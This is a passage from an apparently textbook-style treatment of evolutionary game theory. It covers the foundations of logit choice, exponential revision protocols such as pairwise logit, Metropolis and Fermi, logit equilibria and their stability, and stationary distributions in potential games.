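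The converse of the theorem is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more strategies, no distribution of shocks produces the choice probabilities given by the cost function V(y) = −Σ_j log y_j, which Harsanyi studied in 1973. Random utility imposes conditions on how several payoffs interact that a control-cost model need not satisfy. For instance, if strategy j's payoff rises, a given increase in k's payoff must then reduce the probability of choosing i by less than it would have before, because j has already replaced i as the best choice in some of the draws where k would have.

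Some results about populations depend on the kind of perturbation. In Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, convergence in potential games holds for both kinds. The result for supermodular games, in which higher-numbered strategies become more attractive to others when some agents switch to them, needs the extra structure of random shocks.

### Luce's choice axiom

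The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started in 1959 from a condition on choices and made no assumption about what goes on in the agent's mind. Write P_A(i) for the probability of choosing i from a menu A. Luce's axiom requires that

P_A(i)/P_A(j) = P_B(i)/P_B(j)

for any two menus A and B that contain both i and j. Economists know this condition as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that every option has a positive chance on every menu. Let S be the full set of options, and define weights w_i = P_S(i)/P_S(1). By the axiom, P_A(i)/P_A(j) = w_i/w_j on every menu A. Since the probabilities on A sum to one,

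P_A(i) = w_i / Σ_{j∈A} w_j.

Any positive weight w_i can be written as exp(v_i), so putting the rule in logit form adds no assumption. The axiom does not connect the weights to the payoffs of a game. For example, weights equal to the payoffs themselves would satisfy it. Payoffs of 2 and 1 would then give odds of 2 to 1, and adding 10 to both payoffs would reduce the odds to 12 to 11.

The weights must be exponential if choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences. Let the weight be a continuous, increasing function w of the payoff. If adding c to every payoff leaves all odds unchanged, then the ratio g(c) = w(a + c)/w(a) must be the same for every a. Adding c and then d gives g(c + d) = g(c)g(d), and the only continuous increasing solutions are g(c) = exp(c/η) with η > 0. So w(a) is proportional to exp(a/η).

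Hofbauer and Sandholm arrive at the exponential another way. Chen, Friedman and Thisse had proposed choice probabilities of the form w(π_i)/Σ_k w(π_k), with any increasing differentiable w, as a simple model of bounded rationality. Logit is the only rule of this form that either shocks or control costs can generate. Both models require ∂C_i/∂π_j to equal ∂C_j/∂π_i, and for these rules that means

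w′(π_i)/w(π_i) = w′(π_j)/w(π_j)

at all payoffs. The ratio must therefore be a constant, 1/η, and w must be exponential. For a game with a fixed list of strategies this argument is more relevant than Luce's, since agents in such a game only ever face one menu.

### Blume and statistical mechanics

Lawrence Blume came to the rule from physics. A physical system in contact with a heat bath occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in suitable units. Replacing −E with payoff and T with η gives the logit formula. *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* likewise compares players who maximize payoffs to particles that minimize their interaction energy.

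In Blume's (1993) *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, players occupy the sites of a grid, one per site. Each player uses one action against every neighbour, earns the sum of the payoffs, and revises that action when a Poisson clock rings. Under the model's noisy rule, as Blume (1994) describes it in *How Noise Matters*, the log odds of choosing one strategy over another are proportional to the difference in their payoffs. In potential games, the long-run distribution over configurations of all players' strategies then has the same exponential form, known as a Gibbs distribution. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, trace such models of interacting agents in economics back to Föllmer in 1974.

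The physicist Edwin Jaynes interpreted the formula through information theory in 1957. Logit has the greatest entropy of all probability distributions with a given average payoff, and 1/η is the multiplier on that constraint. This justifies logit as the least committal guess for an observer who knows only the agents' average payoff, but it does not explain why an agent would behave that way. In *Population Games* (1995), Blume attributes random choice to experimentation, random preferences and, above all, unmodelled bounded rationality.

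Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, supply a behavioural story that uses the same physics. Their players choose a number, such as a price or a level of effort, and keep adjusting it in the direction that raises their expected payoff π(x). Random noise with variance σ² per unit of time disturbs the adjustment. The Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that drift and diffuse, describes how the probability density f(x) of decisions evolves. In a steady state the drift towards higher payoffs balances the spreading, so

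π′(x)f(x) = (σ²/2)f′(x).

Dividing by f(x) and integrating shows that f(x) is proportional to exp(π(x)/η) with η = σ²/2. Although the noise is normal, the result is logit, not probit, because the noise disturbs the gradual adjustment rather than a single comparison of payoffs. This derivation suits decisions that agents can change in small steps, so it does not directly apply to a choice between stag and hare.

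### Costly information

In Matějka and McKay's model, agents do not know the payoffs and must pay to learn about them. An agent starts with a prior belief about the payoff vector v and may acquire any signal about it, at a cost of λ times the expected reduction in entropy. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask. A good strategy never uses two signals that lead to the same action, since telling them apart costs something and changes nothing. The agent's problem therefore reduces to choosing P_i(v), the probability of taking action i when the true payoffs are v, so as to maximize the prior expectation of

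Σ_i P_i(v) v_i − λ Σ_i P_i(v) log(P_i(v)/P_i⁰),

where P_i⁰ is the average of P_i(v) over the prior. This looks like the control-cost problem, except that the agent now pays for departing from an average pattern of behaviour instead of from a uniform lottery. The solution is

P_i(v) = P_i⁰ exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P_j⁰ exp(v_j/λ).

If the actions are interchangeable in the prior, every P_i⁰ is 1/n and the formula is logit with η = λ. Otherwise, the choice probabilities also depend on habit, meaning how often each action is chosen on average. Suppose λ is 1 minute and a commuter takes the second route three times as often as the first on average. On a day when the first route is a minute faster, the odds of taking it are e/3 ≈ 0.91, so the commuter is still slightly more likely to take the second.

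This foundation does not restrict the kind of errors agents make, and it explains why mistakes that greatly reduce payoffs are rare, since agents are most attentive where attention improves their payoffs most. But the condition for plain logit fits poorly with a population that has spent years at one convention. A hunter who has nearly always seen hare yield the higher payoff can reasonably expect the same today. If he made the best use of his limited attention, he would then choose hare more often than logit allows.

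### Duplicate strategies

Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with a now-standard example. A traveller is indifferent between a train and a bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Under logit, the train and the two buses each have probability 1/3, so adding the second bus lowers the train's share from 1/2 to 1/3. Most people would expect the train to keep its 1/2 and each bus to get 1/4.

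The problem arises because the random utility derivation assumes that the shocks are independent. Whatever makes a traveller favour the red bus also makes them favour the blue one, so the two shocks should be nearly identical. Allowing correlated shocks removes the problem, but the choice rule is then no longer logit. Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem still applies if the correlation is not perfect.

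Matějka and McKay's agents treat duplicates as one action if they know in advance that the payoffs are equal. In their version of the example, each bus is fast or slow with equal probability and has a payoff of 1 or 0, while the train always has a payoff of 1/2. If the two buses always run at the same speed, travellers take a bus half the time in total. If exactly one bus is always fast, travellers never take the train and use all their attention to find the fast bus. This reply also departs from plain logit, because the two buses and the train are not interchangeable in the prior. It also allows a new option to raise the probability of an old one, which no random utility model can do. For example, a new gamble may make it worthwhile to learn the state of the world, and the agent may then discover that a neglected action is the best one.

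Under logit, having m copies of a strategy multiplies its weight by m, which is equivalent to a payoff bonus of η log m. With η = 1 minute, a second bus of the same kind adds a bonus of 0.69 minutes. The bonus vanishes as η goes to zero, so this distortion is most serious in applications with substantial noise, where the results can depend on how finely the modeller divides up the strategies.

### The scale of η

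In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the game unchanged, but under logit it changes behaviour unless η also rises tenfold. If payoffs are in money, switching from dollars to cents doesn't affect behaviour as long as one converts η as well. The formula doesn't determine whether a noise level of 25 cents in one game should also apply in another with stakes of thousands of dollars.

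In the rational inattention model, λ is the price of information, so it stays fixed while agents pay more attention as the stakes rise. Anderson and colleagues cite some support from experiments in which people rejected low offers less often when the sum to be divided was larger. But whether λ stays fixed depends on the cost function. In an earlier formulation by Christopher Sims, agents have a fixed capacity for processing information. Matějka and McKay point out that λ is then the shadow price of that capacity, which may differ from one decision problem to the next. This is a problem for results that hold at a given positive η, but not for results in the limit as η goes to zero, because rescaling does not change the limit.

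### Fresh and independent shocks

Besides having the right distribution, the shocks in the evolutionary model must be independent across agents, and each agent must draw new ones at every revision. Hofbauer and Sandholm make both assumptions in their 2005 paper. They suggest that the shocks represent small random influences on behaviour or, when they are large, a taste for variety.

Lasting differences between people would have different effects from fresh shocks at each revision. In the Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3, suppose everyone hunts hare and η = 0.25. A revising agent chooses stag with probability 1/(1 + e^8), or about once in 3,000 revisions. With fresh shocks, each of 100 hunters will eventually try stag, and at some point enough will do so together to end the hare convention. If each hunter instead draws one pair of shocks and keeps it for life, the same probability is the chance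 that a given hunter would choose stag even when everyone else hunts hare. With probability 0.97, a population of 100 has no such hunter and never leaves the hare convention.

Shocks that all agents share would not average out, even in a large population. If bad weather makes hunting stag look worse to everyone at once, many of the hunters who revise that day switch together. Neither the mean dynamic nor the stationary distribution for independent shocks would then describe the population's behaviour. The standard assumption of independent shocks suits lapses of attention and passing moods better than stable tastes or public news.

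### Convenience and the functional form

Economists also use logit because it is easy to work with. Its probabilities have a closed form for any number of strategies, and its odds are simple enough that the detailed balance equations can be solved in potential games. The rule has less support than its number of derivations may suggest. Control costs, Jaynes's argument and rational inattention all use entropy, so they are closer to one argument in three settings than to three independent ones. The random utility derivation relies on a distribution that happens to give the same formula.

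Some results do not depend on the logit formula. In a potential game, the mean dynamic raises f(x) − V(x) until the population comes to rest, for any shocks that satisfy Hofbauer and Sandholm's conditions. Blume accepted that leaving the source of noise unmodelled is defensible only if the conclusions hold when the noise changes. He found that many noise processes select the same equilibrium in two-strategy coordination games with random matching. With more strategies or nonlinear payoffs, the form of the noise can change the long-run prediction, so using logit then requires evidence about how people make mistakes.

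### Logit quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 as a generalization of Nash equilibrium to players who make errors. Each player's mixed strategy is a noisy best response to the mixed strategies of the others, so the players' beliefs about one another are correct even though their choices are imperfect. With logit as the noisy response, a symmetric equilibrium in a population game is a state x that satisfies

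x_i = exp(F_i(x)/η) / Σ_k exp(F_k(x)/η) for every i.

These are exactly the rest points of the logit mean dynamic. In the Stag Hunt with η = 0.25, there are three, each close to a Nash equilibrium. At η = 1 only one remains, with about 20 percent hunting stag, so enough noise can eliminate an equilibrium as well as shift it.

The equilibrium concept is static, so it does not describe how players come to hold correct beliefs or distinguish between the three states at η = 0.25. Under the mean dynamic, however, a population that starts slightly to either side of the middle state, where 76.5 percent hunt stag, moves away from it towards one of the other two. In potential games, the logit dynamic always increases the potential plus η times the entropy of the population state. Anderson and colleagues use a function of the same form to prove that their directional learning process is stable.

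## Exponential revision protocols: definition, members and rest points

Exponential protocols keep the exponential odds of the logit rule but let an agent's current strategy affect the choice. Even when agents consider one alternative at a time, or know only their own payoff, the mean dynamic can have the same rest points as under logit choice.

### The definition

Sandholm had added a section on exponential revision protocols to his book by September 2009. As Sandholm defined it in a talk the following year, a direct exponential protocol has switching rates of the form

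ρ_ij(π) = exp(ψ(π_i, π_j)/η) / d_ij(π),

where the functions ψ and d satisfy two conditions:

ψ(π_i, π_j) − ψ(π_j, π_i) = π_j − π_i and d_ij(π) = d_ji(π).

The function ψ describes how an agent playing i responds to the payoffs of i and j. Swapping the two strategies must change ψ by exactly the payoff difference. The positive number d_ij slows switches between i and j, and must do so equally in both directions. It may depend on all the payoffs and may differ between pairs of strategies.

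Dividing one rate by the other removes the friction and leaves the payoff difference:

ρ_ij/ρ_ji = exp([ψ(π_i, π_j) − ψ(π_j, π_i)]/η) · d_ji/d_ij = exp((π_j − π_i)/η).

The converse also holds. Given any positive rates with this ratio, set ψ = (π_j − π_i)/2 and d_ij = exp((π_j − π_i)/(2η))/ρ_ij. The ratio makes d_ij equal to d_ji, so the protocol has the required form. Positive rates therefore belong to the class exactly when they satisfy the identity, and ψ and d are only a convenient way to write them.

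The symmetry of d excludes some plausible frictions. Suppose commuters hesitate before switching between the car and the train. If the hesitation halves the switching rate in both directions, the ratio of the two rates is unchanged. If it halves only the rate of switching to the train, because a season ticket is a nuisance to buy but easy to let lapse, the ratio is halved. This affects the comparison between the two as much as lowering the train's payoff by η log 2, or about 3.5 minutes at η = 5 minutes.

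### Five ways to respond to payoffs

Sandholm lists five choices of ψ. The table compares them for the commuter with routes of 20, 21 and 23 minutes, giving the rates between the two faster routes for η = 1 and d = 1. Payoffs are minutes saved relative to the slowest route, so π = (3, 2, 0). As before, [a]_+ is the positive part of a, while [a]_− is −a if a is negative and zero otherwise.

| ψ(π_i, π_j) | What the rate responds to | Rate from 21 to 20 minutes | Rate from 20 to 21 minutes | Ratio |
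|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_j | candidate's payoff | 20.09 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| −π_i | own payoff | 0.135 | 0.050 | 2.72 |
| (π_j − π_i)/2 | payoff difference | 1.65 | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| [π_j − π_i]_+ | gains only | 2.72 | 1 | 2.72 |
| −[π_j − π_i]_− | losses only | 1 | 0.37 | 2.72 |

Commuters who respond to the candidate's payoff switch about 150 times as fast as those who respond to their own, but the ratio of the switching rates in the two directions is e in every row. Any admissible ψ equals half the payoff difference plus a term that stays the same when the two payoffs are swapped. This term is plus or minus the average of the two payoffs in the first two rows, and plus or minus half the absolute payoff difference in the last two. It cancels from the ratio, so it affects only how fast commuters switch.

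With constant d, the speed of revision under the first two choices depends on the general level of payoffs. If every route becomes a minute faster, commuters who respond to the candidate route's payoff switch e times as often, and those who respond to their current route's payoff switch 1/e times as often. A modeller who wants the speed of revision to be independent of the general payoff level needs one of the other three choices, or a d that offsets the change.

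An agent who follows the second row needs to know only the payoff of their current route. They leave it at a higher rate when that payoff is lower, and they choose the next route without considering its payoff. The ratio of the switching rates between two routes is still exponential in their payoff difference.

### Logit, pairwise logit and Metropolis

Logit choice responds to the candidate's payoff, ψ = π_j, with the same friction for every pair of strategies:

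d_ij = Σ_k exp(π_k/η).

Under the pairwise logit protocol, which Sandholm and Staudigl include among their examples, a revising agent draws one of the other n − 1 strategies at random and applies the logit rule to that strategy and the current one. Again ψ = π_j, but now

d_ij = (n − 1)[exp(π_i/η) + exp(π_j/η)].

This sum is the same when i and j are swapped, so the protocol counts as exponential. Agents using it need to know only two payoffs, whereas agents using the logit rule need to know all n.

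Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues introduced the Metropolis rule in physics in 1953, for computer simulations of interacting particles. The agent again draws a candidate strategy at random, always accepts it if it is at least as good as the current one, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−loss/η). This is the "losses only" choice of ψ, with d_ij = n − 1.

| Protocol | Rate from 21 to 20 minutes | Rate from 20 to 21 minutes | Ratio |
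|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.705 | 0.260 | 2.72 |
| Pairwise logit | 0.366 | 0.134 | 2.72 |
| Metropolis | 0.500 | 0.184 | 2.72 |

Logit is the only direct member whose rates sum to one and do not depend on the agent's current strategy. If agents choose j with probability σ_j whatever they are playing now, the ratio ρ_ij/ρ_ji is σ_j/σ_i. Setting this equal to exp((π_j − π_i)/η) for every pair makes σ_j proportional to exp(π_j/η), which is the logit rule. Any other member involves some kind of inertia or narrow attention, since an agent's next choice depends on their current strategy.

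Any weighted sum of exponential protocols with the same η is also an exponential protocol, because it still satisfies ρ_ij = exp((π_j − π_i)/η) ρ_ji. For example, agents who use logit at some revisions and Metropolis at others follow an exponential protocol if η is the same in both.

A protocol that mixes noise levels is not exponential. Suppose an agent with two strategies applies the logit rule with η = 1 at half of all revisions, when tired, and with η = 0.25 at the other half. At a payoff difference of 1, the overall log odds of choosing the better strategy are 1.79. An exponential protocol would double this to 3.57 at a difference of 2, but the mixture gives only 2.76, because nearly all mistakes at large payoff differences happen when the agent is tired. If people's noise levels vary from day to day, a single exponential protocol will overstate how quickly mistakes become rarer as the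 payoff difference grows.

### Rules outside the class

Best response with mutations, probit choice and Smith's pairwise comparison protocol fail the test, each in a different way. The table gives the rate of switching to the better of two strategies divided by the rate of switching back. In the first three columns, the noise is set so that this ratio is e when the payoffs differ by 1. This requires an error probability of 0.27 for the mutation rule and a standard deviation of about 1.15 for each payoff shock in probit choice.

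| Payoff difference | Exponential | Best response with mutations | Probit | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 8.2 | infinite |
| 4 | 55 | 2.7 | 145 | infinite |

Under best response with mutations, the ratio is (1 − ε)/ε for any positive payoff difference, where ε is the error probability, so it can equal the exponential protocol's ratio at no more than one difference. Probit is hard to distinguish from an exponential protocol when payoff differences are small, but its log odds eventually grow with the square of the difference, so large mistakes become much rarer. Choices between two strategies with a moderate payoff gap would be a poor test of probit against an exponential protocol.

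Under Smith's protocol nobody switches to a worse strategy, so when strategies i and j have different payoffs, one of the two switching rates between them is zero. Adding a uniform mutation rate ε makes both rates positive, but if j is the better strategy, the ratio of the rate from i to j to the reverse rate is 1 + (π_j − π_i)/ε, which grows linearly with the payoff difference instead of exponentially.

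### Imitative exponential protocols and the Fermi rule

Sandholm defines the imitative version by adding the chance of meeting someone who plays j:

ρ_ij(π, x) = x_j exp(ψ(π_i, π_j)/η) / d_ij(π, x).

The condition on ψ is the same as before. The friction may now depend on the population state, so the symmetry condition requires a switch and its reversal to have equal friction, d_ij(π, x) = d_ji(π, y), where y is the state after the switch. The rates r_ij, which exclude the factor x_j, again satisfy r_ij/r_ji = exp((π_j − π_i)/η).

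Two of the exponential protocols are variants of imitation rules from the earlier classification. Under imitation of success, agents copy another agent at a rate that is linear in that agent's payoff. Making the rate exponential in that payoff gives the exponential protocol with ψ = π_j. The corresponding change to imitation driven by dissatisfaction gives the one with ψ = −π_i.

In biology and statistical physics the usual member is the Fermi rule. An agent playing i meets a random other agent, who plays j, and copies them with probability

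1/(1 + exp(−(π_j − π_i)/η)).

The name comes from the Fermi–Dirac distribution of quantum physics, which has the same S-shaped formula. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(π_j/η) turns the probability into

exp(π_j/η)/(exp(π_i/η) + exp(π_j/η)).

In the pairwise logit rule, ψ = π_j and the denominator is a symmetric friction. The Fermi rule is the same, except that the agent finds a candidate strategy by sampling a member of the population instead of drawing from a list of strategies.

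Biologists usually read such a formula differently. As Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, biological models mostly treat strategies as genetically coded, with success measured by reproduction. "Copying" then stands for the death of an i player and the birth of a j player in its place. Biologists call 1/η the intensity of selection, and a high η means that survival is largely a matter of luck. Its mean dynamic, from the general formula for imitative protocols, is

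dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh((F_i − F_j)/(2η)).

Since tanh(z) ≈ z for small z, this dynamic is nearly the replicator dynamic, running at speed 1/(2η), when η is large compared with the payoff differences. When η is small, tanh is close to ±1, and agents copy almost anyone who does better, however slightly.

Under the imitative logit rule, ρ_ij is proportional to x_j exp(π_j/η). The rule has the same form as the choice rule of Matějka and McKay's inattentive agents, with the current shares x in place of habit. Its friction is the sum of exp(π_k/η) over strategies k, weighted by their shares x_k. If that sum covers only the other agents, it is the same before and after an agent switches, as the symmetry condition requires.

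### Why direct members share their rest points

Hold the payoffs fixed for a moment. The flow of agents from i to j is x_i ρ_ij and the flow back is x_j ρ_ji. By the ratio identity, these flows are equal exactly when

x_j/x_i = exp((π_j − π_i)/η).

If the flows between every pair of strategies balance, x is the logit distribution L(π), which is a rest point under every direct exponential protocol, whatever the speeds. The definitions rule out rest points with unbalanced flows, such as one where agents circulate steadily from strategy 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

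To see why, write G_i = F_i − η log x_i for the virtual payoff of strategy i and V_i for dx_i/dt. Pairing each flow with its reverse gives

Σ_i V_i G_i = ½ Σ_i Σ_j (x_i ρ_ij − x_j ρ_ji)(G_j − G_i).

The ratio identity implies

G_j − G_i = η log[x_i ρ_ij/(x_j ρ_ji)].

The second factor in each term is therefore positive exactly when the first is, so no term can be negative. At a rest point every V_i is zero, so the sum and each of its terms are zero, and the flows between each pair of strategies balance. No rest point lies on the boundary, because every unused strategy has an inflow and no outflow.

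This argument holds however payoffs depend on the state, so in every population game the rest points under every direct exponential protocol are the logit equilibria, the states with x = L(F(x)). An analyst therefore can't tell from a rest point whether the agents weigh all strategies at once, compare two at a time or react only to their own payoff.

The same sum also proves convergence in potential games. There it equals the rate of change of a function, the potential plus η times the entropy of x, and it is positive except at logit equilibria. This function therefore rises everywhere else under every direct exponential protocol, including those that neither random shocks nor control costs can produce.

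### Different paths, and sometimes different stability

With two strategies, members differ only in speed. Let x be the share playing strategy 1, and let Δ be its payoff advantage. Since ρ_01 = exp(Δ/η)ρ_10, the mean dynamic is

dx/dt = ρ_10 · [(1 − x)exp(Δ/η) − x].

The bracket is the same for every direct member with a given η, and the factor in front is positive. So these members all move the state in the same direction from any point, and the same rest points are stable under each of them.

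With three strategies this agreement can break down. Consider the payoffs

F_1 = 2x_1 − x_2 + x_3,
F_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 − x_3,
F_3 = 4/3 − x_1 + x_2 − 2x_3,

with η = 1/3. At the even split every strategy earns 2/3, so the even split is a logit equilibrium. Linearizing the logit dynamic there shows that small deviations shrink roughly like e^(−t/3) as the population spirals inwards. Now let agents switch between strategies 1 and 2 at four times the logit rate, in both directions, and leave all other rates alone. The protocol is still exponential, because only the friction d_12 has changed. But small deviations now grow roughly like e^(2t/3), and the population spirals away from the even split.

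In this game, strategies 1 and 2 each earn more as more players use them, while strategy 3 earns less. Faster switching between strategies 1 and 2 strengthens the feedback that pushes the population away from the even split, but not the feedback that pulls it back. A prediction that depends on a logit equilibrium being stable may therefore need evidence about switching speeds, even if the ratios are known.

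### Where imitators come to rest

Imitative members have different rest points. Under any imitative protocol, strategy i's percentage growth rate is the sum of x_j(r_ji − r_ij) over all j, and by the ratio identity r_ji exceeds r_ij exactly when F_i exceeds F_j. If every strategy is in use, the sum for a strategy with the highest payoff has no negative terms, and it has a positive term if some strategy earns less. The population can therefore rest only if all payoffs are equal, which makes the state a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, equal payoffs make every term zero, so the population rests. On the boundary, the same argument applies only to the strategies in use, which allows spurious rest points such as all drivers on the second road.

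Noise therefore shifts the interior rest points of direct members but not those of imitative members. In the earlier Stag Hunt example, with η = 0.25 and 70 percent hunting stag, the share of stag hunters falls at rate 0.10 under logit. Under the Fermi rule it rises at rate 0.7 × 0.3 × tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.04, because stag has a slightly higher payoff. The directions differ because agents who choose almost at random from a list of strategies pull the population towards an even split, whereas agents who copy almost at random reproduce the current shares on average. With copying, any remaining response to payoffs therefore determines the direction.

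Positive correlation therefore holds exactly for imitative exponential protocols, but only approximately for logit. Under the imitative protocols, the potential itself rises in a potential game until the population comes to rest.

### When the logit dynamic converges

A game with a concave potential has only one logit equilibrium at each noise level η, and the population reaches it from every starting point. In the two-road example, 57 percent of drivers take the first road at η = 1 and 65 percent at η = 0.1, and the share tends to two thirds as η approaches zero.

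A second favourable class doesn't require a potential. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call F a stable game if

Σ_i (y_i − x_i)(F_i(y) − F_i(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

A game is stable, roughly, if when some agents switch, the strategies they join improve by less than the strategies they leave. Traffic games are stable because a road gets slower as drivers move to it. Zero-sum games are also stable, as is Rock-Paper-Scissors if the gain from a win is at least as large as the loss from a defeat. In every stable game, the logit dynamic has exactly one rest point, and the population converges to it from any initial state.

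For the proof, Hofbauer and Sandholm use a function that measures how far agents are from choosing optimally when precision is costly. In the logit case it is

Λ(x) = η log Σ_i exp(F_i(x)/η) − Σ_i x_i (F_i(x) − η log x_i).

The first part is the highest value of expected payoff minus control cost that a choice of probabilities can reach at the current payoffs. The second part is the value the population gets by playing x. Their difference is never negative, and it is zero only at a logit equilibrium. Under the logit dynamic it changes at the rate

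dΛ/dt = Σ_i Σ_j V_i (∂F_i/∂x_j) V_j − Σ_i V_i G_i.

In a stable game the first sum is at most zero, because when agents switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt rise by no more, on average, than the payoffs of those they abandon. The second sum is the same as before and is positive except at rest points. So Λ falls until the population reaches the equilibrium.

This calculation relies on the population state moving straight toward the target L(F(x)) under logit choice, so it doesn't apply to pairwise logit or Metropolis. For direct members with continuous rates, a linearization shows that the equilibrium of a stable game attracts all nearby states. Global convergence needs a separate argument. Positive correlation is not enough, because Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a dynamic that has this property but doesn't converge in a stable game. Their convergence results for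 target dynamics also require the switching rates to be the gradient of a single function, as the logit probabilities are.

The third class consists of supermodular games, such as the Stag Hunt with hare as strategy 1 and stag as strategy 2. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that the dynamic preserves order in these games, so a population that starts with more weight on high strategies than another always has more. Under a mild extra condition, almost every starting point leads to a logit equilibrium. The exceptions are states such as the unstable middle rest point of the Stag Hunt.

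Traffic models often fall outside all three classes once drivers differ, for example in how much a toll matters to them. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove global convergence for some of these cases. In their games, a strategy is a sequence of choices, such as one road out of several on each stage of a journey. Its payoff is a sum with one term per stage, and each term falls or stays the same as the chosen road fills up. Groups may differ in their payoff functions and in how they contribute to congestion. For every η, there is a single logit equilibrium, and the dynamic converges to it from every starting point. The theorem covers routes made of parallel roads joined in series, but not general road networks.

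### How rest points appear and vanish

Cianfanelli and Como also prove two results for arbitrary population games. If η is low enough, every strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one at which any switch would lower the agent's payoff, has a stable logit equilibrium close to it. If η is high enough, the game has only one logit equilibrium, which attracts every starting point exponentially fast and approaches the even split as η grows. For this second result, it is sufficient that η exceeds the game's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast payoffs change with the state. A game with several strict equilibria therefore loses some of its stable rest points as the noise rises.

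One of their examples is a coordination game in which action 1 pays x_1 and action 2 pays 2x_2. The payoff difference is 3x_1 − 2, the same as between stag and hare when h = 2 and s = 3, so the two games have the same logit equilibria. Solving the equilibrium condition for the noise level gives

η = (3x − 2)/log(x/(1 − x)),

where x is the share hunting stag. As x goes from 2/3 to 1, the right side climbs from zero to about 0.321, at x ≈ 0.88, and then falls back to zero. For η below 0.321 there are thus two rest points in this range, an unstable one and a stable one above it.

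| Noise level η | Unstable rest point | Stable stag rest point |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.976 |
| 0.30 | 0.815 | 0.938 |
| 0.321 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| above 0.321 | none | none |

At η = 0.321 the two meet and disappear. The stag convention then collapses, and the population moves to a state with about 0.2 percent stag hunters. Reducing the noise does not restore the stag convention over moderate time spans, because the hare convention is also stable at low noise. These thresholds also apply to pairwise logit and Metropolis agents, since all direct members have the same rest points and, with two strategies, the same stability.

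If the two conventions are equally good, with payoffs x_1 and x_2, the even split is a rest point at every noise level η. It is stable for η above 1/2. As η falls below 1/2, it becomes unstable and two stable rest points branch off, one on each side.

With more than two strategies, the population may not settle. Cianfanelli and Como simulated a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays 2, so each strategy is the best reply to itself. At η = 0.2 the population went to one of the three conventions, depending on where it started. At η = 0.5 it approached a closed cycle, and at η = 1 it converged to equal shares. Linearization shows that equal shares become stable at η = 2/3, which is consistent with the simulations. Moderate noise can therefore eliminate the conventions before it is strong enough to make behaviour uniform.

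### Agents who sample their opponents

All of these results assume that agents know the current payoffs and make mistakes only in responding to them. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) adds errors in agents' information about payoffs. A revising agent observes k randomly drawn opponents, treats the strategy shares in this sample as those of the whole population, and applies the logit rule to the resulting payoff estimates. The odds of choosing one strategy over another are then a ratio of choice probabilities averaged over all possible samples, so in general they are not exponential in the true payoff difference.

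Very small samples can eliminate equilibria. In the Stag Hunt with η = 0.25, let each agent observe one hunter. An agent who sees a stag hunter expects 3 from stag and 2 from hare, and chooses stag with probability 0.982. An agent who sees a hare hunter expects nothing from stag and chooses it with probability 0.0003. The mean dynamic is

dx/dt = 0.982x + 0.0003(1 − x) − x,

which has a single rest point, with about 2 percent hunting stag, whereas the dynamic for fully informed logit agents has three.

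Osawa proves that with k = 1 every population game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, which attracts all starting points, and that the same is true with k = 2 if there are two strategies. In two-strategy coordination games with larger samples, if one strategy is the best response whenever at least a share 1/k of the population plays it, the equilibrium is unique at every noise level and converges to the state where everyone plays that strategy as η goes to zero. This is because one player using the strategy in a sample of k is then enough to make it look best. Hare meets this condition for k = 2, since it is the best response whenever more than a third of the population hunts hare.

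When k is large, sampling changes logit behaviour only slightly, and Osawa shows that the change is equivalent to adjusting the payoffs in two ways. The first adjustment is a premium for strategies whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the alternatives. The second arises when payoffs are nonlinear, because sampling errors then don't average out and agents overestimate payoffs that are convex in the state.

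With two strategies and linear payoffs, only the first premium matters, and it favours whichever strategy agents choose less often. At 70 percent stag hunters and η = 0.25, samples of 100 lower the probability of choosing stag from 0.599 to about 0.592. The premium grows as η falls, since an agent who responds sharply to payoffs also responds sharply to errors in them. The approximation is accurate only while sampling errors, which are of order 1/√k, are small compared with η. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, the sampling errors and the choice shocks remain comparable in size. Osawa finds that under this scaling, the equilibrium near a fully mixed Nash equilibrium of a linear game lies at a distance of order 1/√k from it. The size and direction of the shift depend on both the normally distributed sampling errors and the extreme value choice shocks.

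## Exact long-run distributions in potential games

In a potential game, all direct exponential protocols have the same rest points and, at any given population size N and noise level η, the same stationary distribution μ, which has an explicit formula. Sandholm pairs this theorem with one for imitative exponential protocols, whose formula lacks one factor. Because of that factor, populations using the two kinds of protocol can spend their time in very different states when mistakes are common, although they favour the same states as mistakes become rare.

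### Direct protocols

Suppose that N agents with clever payoffs play a game with potential f^N and follow a direct exponential protocol. The stationary distribution is then

μ(x) = (1/K) · N!/∏_k (Nx_k)! · exp(f^N(x)/η),

where the constant K makes the weights sum to one. The fraction in the middle is the multinomial coefficient. It counts the ways to assign N agents to strategies so that exactly Nx_k of them play each strategy k.

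To prove this, it is enough to check detailed balance between states that differ by one agent's switch, since agents revise one at a time and the process makes no other moves. Let y = x + (e_j − e_i)/N be the state that results from x when one agent switches from i to j. The process moves from x to y with probability x_i ρ_ij/R and back with probability y_j ρ_ji/R, so detailed balance requires

μ(y)/μ(x) = (x_i/y_j) · (ρ_ij/ρ_ji).

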